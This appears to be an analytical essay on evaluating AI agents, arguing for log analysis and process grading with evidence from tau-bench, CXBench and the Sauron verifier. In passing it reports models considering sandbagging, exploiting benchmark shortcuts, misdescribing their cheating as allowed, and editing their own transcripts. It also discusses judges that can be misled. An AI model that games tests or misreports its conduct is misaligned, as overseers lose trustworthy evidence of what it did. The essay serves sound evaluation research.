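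1. Companies use benchmark scores to decide whether to deploy agents. They infer an ability from the score, and infer from the ability that the agent will be useful and safe at work.
2. An outcome-only score reduces each attempt to a pass or a fail.
3. Each of these inferences can fail without any change in the score.
4. Logs contain evidence of such failures.
5. Designers can't prevent all the failures in advance, because agents find shortcuts that nobody foresaw.
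6. Log analysis is therefore necessary for credible evaluation, though not sufficient.

Plenty of evidence supports the third step, and some of it concerns scores that are too low. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, raised results on a security benchmark by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. In another case, OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its output didn't show that it had considered underperforming.

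The conclusion that log analysis is necessary is too strong for some claims. Someone who wants a proof of a particular theorem can check the proof with a trusted program and ignore the log. Evaluators can also catch some shortcuts by changing the task and running the agent again. Log analysis is necessary when the claim is about how the agent behaved or when evaluators have no other way to rule out a shortcut, and most agent benchmarks still fall into one of these two cases.

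One of the three objections that Kirgis and colleagues answer is that benchmarks just need better design. They agree in theory, but argue that longer and more open tasks will surprise even the most careful designers.

Others argue that success through an unforeseen shortcut should still count, because it shows some ability and separate tests can check for dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working after a small change to the scaffold or environment. This is a good reply when the shortcut exists only in the test, like an exposed answer file, but a poor one when the shortcut would work just as well for a customer.

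The last, more practical objection is that log analysis relies on model judges, which also have to be evaluated, and that having a model read million-token transcripts is expensive. The reply is that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still analyse transcripts competently. The paper's own case study gives this claim mixed support.

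### Half of the airline tasks

The case study covers 13 models' attempts at the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and that the more capable agents failed relatively often. Two model judges then read failed attempts alongside the policy and the answer key, and people checked every task. They concluded that 25 tasks were faulty: in nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and the other eight had database or grading errors.

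Without these tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is equivalent to 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so agents almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently, as one would expect if correct work was being marked as a failure. But the judges' instructions covered only failed attempts, so the review could find false rejections but not false passes. In 13 of the remaining 25 tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and an agent can pass that kind of task by doing nothing.

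GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but in the logs, customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often. The database check probably failed most of those attempts, since an improper refund changes a record. From the logs, an airline could also learn why they failed, which it would want to know before letting customers talk to the agent.

The model judges found most of the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 12 of which the human reviewers had cleared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, nine of which they had cleared. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand in 2025, and they disagreed with the human reviewers on nine.

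### A bank dispute with two verdicts

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields and gives every attempt one verdict for its outcome and another for its process.

In their main example, a customer tells a bank's agent about a transaction she didn't authorise. The bank wants written confirmation of any dispute that a customer reports orally. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, it must tell her so and give her the address when she makes the report. Two agents file identical disputes, but only agent A gives her this information:

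| Check | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The filed dispute matches the facts | Yes | Yes |
| The customer confirmed the draft before it went in | Yes | Yes |
| The agent told her about written confirmation and gave the address | Yes | No |
| Outcome verdict (r_outcome) | 1 | 1 |
| Process verdict (r_process) | 1 | 0 |
| Success (r_outcome × r_process) | 1 | 0 |

Agent B's customer doesn't know that she has to write to the bank, and the dispute record doesn't show this. The designers could have added a "notice given" field to the database, but an agent could fill it in without telling her anything.

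Yu and colleagues wrote 53 "rule cards" for requirements like this one. Each card links a legal source to the situations where it applies, what the agent must do, and what evidence in the transcript would show that it did it. The legal requirements have to be adapted somewhat so that they can be checked. For example, Regulation E ties the notice to the moment of the oral report, but the benchmark checks that the notice comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft, which is easier to find in a transcript. An attempt has to satisfy two kinds of checks. Programs check the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a model judge checks anything that depends on meaning, such as whether the agent promised a result it couldn't guarantee.

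Seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 840 attempts. Of these, 582 passed the outcome check and only 116 passed both:

| Field | Passed on outcome | Passed on both |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| All | 69.3% | 13.8% |

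The ranking of the models changes too. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 tie on outcomes at 77.5%, but GLM-5.1 passes both checks on 21.7% of tasks and DeepSeek on 13.3%. GPT-5.4 does worse than either on outcomes (64.2%) but ranks second for passing both checks (20.8%). Only six of the 21 comparisons between pairs of models were statistically significant, so the new ranking is uncertain.

Yu and colleagues call the other 466 outcome passes "false-passes". The name is fair if a pass is meant to show that an agent handles regulated requests properly. As they point out, the agent didn't necessarily break the law in all 466 cases, because some of the rules come from company procedures.

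The gap also depends heavily on the model judge. In 329 of the 466 cases, the judge was the only part of the grader that rejected the attempt. An expert reviewed 120 attempts by GPT-5.4-mini and accepted 27. The judge accepted 33, including 23 of the expert's 27 and ten that the expert had rejected. On this evidence the judge was slightly too lenient, so the gap can't be explained by the judge being too strict. But the evidence is limited because Yu and colleagues had used the same 120 attempts to refine the judge. The experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, and nobody independently checked the legal interpretations.

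### Comparing claims, actions and the final state

A process grader that reads only the transcript can miss a failure that a database check would catch, as Im's model judge did with the forbidden cancellation. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) present a verifier called Sauron that uses both the transcript and the database. Most of these researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations for AI models.

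In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replies that it has done so. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data, and Sauron checks it like this:

1. An investigating model searches the transcript and the final files in small pieces. It finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
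2. It submits each finding as a claim, with a pointer to the source.
3. A separate verifier fetches the source. A program checks exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the source checks anything that needs interpretation.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict, which Sauron accepts only if verified claims support it. The two totals differ, so the agent hasn't met the criterion.

Another criterion requires the agent to have consulted a particular bank account before reporting the total, and a grader can check this only by reading the transcript. If Sauron runs out of budget before reaching a verdict, it counts the criterion as unmet.

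Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 attempts with 2,586 criteria that people had already graded. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a verifier misses failures or raises false alarms. Sauron scored 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, a verifier that inspects the final state but not the transcript. On the 411 criteria about process, Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf scored 0.90, which is surprisingly high without the transcript. In ordinary attempts, the files and the agent's reply apparently contain a lot of evidence about what the agent did.

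### Planted faults

That evidence is much less useful when the agent's reply is wrong or leaves something out. Sanayei and colleagues took recorded attempts and made 637 pairs, each with a planted fault in one version and a clean version for comparison. There were 13 kinds of fault, with 49 pairs each. The score for each kind is

share of faulty versions graded correctly − share of clean versions graded wrongly.

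A perfect verifier scores 1. Sauron correctly graded 97% of the faulty versions and misgraded 2% of the clean ones, for an overall score of 0.95. Gandalf fell to 0.09 without the transcript. Autorubric, which normally reads only the agent's reply, scored −0.17. Agent-as-a-Judge scored only 0.36, although it could inspect both the transcript and the files.

Two kinds of fault show whether a verifier compares the record with the final state. In a state mismatch, a stored value no longer matches what the agent reported. In a silent write failure, a tool reports saving a value that is missing from the final state. In the airline case, a cancellation tool would report success while the booking stayed active.

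| Verifier | What it could inspect | All faults | State mismatch | Silent write failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Transcript and final state | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf, given the transcript | Transcript and final state | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric, given the transcript | Transcript only | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.20 |
| Archipelago | Changes between the starting and final states | 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

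Without a transcript, Archipelago did well on these two faults but poorly on most others. Giving Gandalf and Autorubric the transcript greatly improved their overall scores but didn't help them detect contradictions between the transcript and the state.

Autorubric probably scored −0.94 on state mismatches because it gave no verdict on most pairs. That is reasonable, since the two versions in a pair differ only in the final state, which Autorubric can't inspect. The scoring counts a missing verdict as an error on both versions, so a verifier that never reaches a verdict scores −1. Sanayei and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that a verifier flags clean versions more often than faulty ones, but that is unlikely here. If Autorubric did give verdicts, it would have the same chance of passing either version and should score about zero.

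Planted faults are also easier to find than real ones. TRAIL is a set of 148 recorded attempts in which people marked 841 errors. Using only the transcripts, Sauron found 73% of the marked locations in research tasks and 43% in software tasks. It got both the location and the type of error right for 44% and 10%, respectively. Sauron did better than the other verifiers, but an evaluator who relied on it would still miss many errors.

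Access to the transcript mattered more than checking claims. In a smaller experiment with 860 decisions, removing the transcript lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, while switching off the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. The full system cost about $3 for each of the 100 human-graded attempts, so expense is not a strong objection to log analysis for tasks of that length.

### Valid work that breaks a process rule

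Anthropic advised grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, out of concern that a process grader will reject good methods its designer didn't foresee. Output checks can also be too rigid, but a process grader checks more steps, so it has more chances to be wrong.

CXBench's insurance tasks, for example, require the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim has the authority to do so. The rule comes from a company workflow, and the cited law doesn't prescribe that order. Of the 466 false-passes, 47 broke this rule, although many of them may have broken other rules too. When Yu and colleagues removed the rule, one model's successes rose from 18 to 24. For the six models other than GPT-4o-mini, removing any other single rule changed a model's total by at most one.

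A larger distortion came from rules about who submits the form. Normally the benchmark's software submits the draft once the customer has confirmed it. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the submission tools instead, and its success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Most of the fall came from the grader's rules, which still prohibited agents from submitting directly. Without those rules, the rate was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

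Model judges can also apply a sensible rule too literally. Sauron disagreed with the human graders on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and in 48 of these cases it read the criterion more strictly than they did. It failed one report for giving a billing date as May 22 when the criterion said May 22, 2026. Another criterion required the agent to recheck its data after the user asked whether a total was complete. The user never asked, and Sauron failed the agent for not rechecking.

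Designers can avoid some of these errors by stating what must be true and letting the agent choose the steps. The requirement "The customer knows where to send her letter before she confirms the draft" allows many conversations that a required sequence of tool calls would rule out. The CXBench task files take this approach to the wording of the notice, which the agent can choose.

### Judges that trust the agent, and records it can change

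A model judge may also accept work it hasn't seen. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, a post from Scale AI, describe a judge that graded a financial memo after their software had dropped the charts. It marked the chart items as correct even though it wrote that it couldn't verify the data. Once it could see the charts, it caught a bar in another agent's chart that showed a loss as a gain. The post also reports that a judge scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

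An agent's description of its own conduct can also mislead a judge, and AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed. Sauron's instructions forbid it to mark a criterion as met just because the agent claimed to have done the work. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway the verifier could still mislead it, and they haven't tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it.

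The transcript may be unreliable, and if the agent can alter it, it is only another output. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, some of the transcripts were not faithful records, and the reviewers had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

Process grading needs a record that the evaluator's software writes and the agent can't edit. CXBench keeps such a record, an append-only log of messages, tool calls and confirmations. Evaluators can also check the record against the final state, as Sauron does.

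Evaluators can test a grader by adding an error to good work and checking whether the score drops. Shi and colleagues changed the most important number in 38 finished documents that had received full marks, then ran the grading programs again. None of the programs failed the altered documents. Of the 38, 25 still gave full marks, and the other 13 reduced the score by at most 10.7%. Evaluators can test a process grader the same way, by deleting the required notice from a good transcript and seeing whether the verdict changes.

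### When the process is part of the construct

Whether to grade the process depends on the claim the score is meant to support. An evaluator can write down the claim, imagine an attempt that reached a correct result by an unexpected route, and ask whether that attempt would still demonstrate the claimed ability. If it wouldn't, the grader should check for that route. Otherwise, a rule against the route adds construct-irrelevant difficulty.

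| Claim | Another route to a correct result | Still an example? | What to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent handles disputes as Regulation E requires | It files the dispute without giving the notice | No | The notice |
| The agent applies the airline's policy | It refuses correctly without checking the purchase date | No | The look-up and the rule it used |
| The agent can exploit the set flaw | It gets the flag through another flaw | No | The flaw used, as ExploitGym's judge does |
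| The agent can prove theorems of this kind | It uses a method nobody expected | Yes | Only the proof |
| The agent can prove theorems of this kind | It copies a leaked proof | No | The proof, and whether the agent copied it |
| The submitted proof is correct | It copies a leaked proof | Yes | Only the proof |

The last three rows involve the same kind of task but need different graders. Any correct proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, but a copied proof is no evidence that the agent can prove theorems. By the same test, the insurance rule in CXBench belongs in the grade if the claim is that an agent follows this company's procedures, but not if the claim is that it obeys the cited law.

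Transcripts can be useful even when the process is not part of the construct. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes a primary question, such as whether an agent can solve a coding challenge, from a secondary one, such as whether the evaluation worked as intended. An evaluator can read transcripts to check whether any agent interfered with the proof checker, without penalizing unusual proofs.

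The same applies to the airline agent that misread the policy on cheap tickets. If the airline's claim covers only the state of the bookings, the evaluator should still count the agent's correct refusal as a pass and report the misreading alongside the score.
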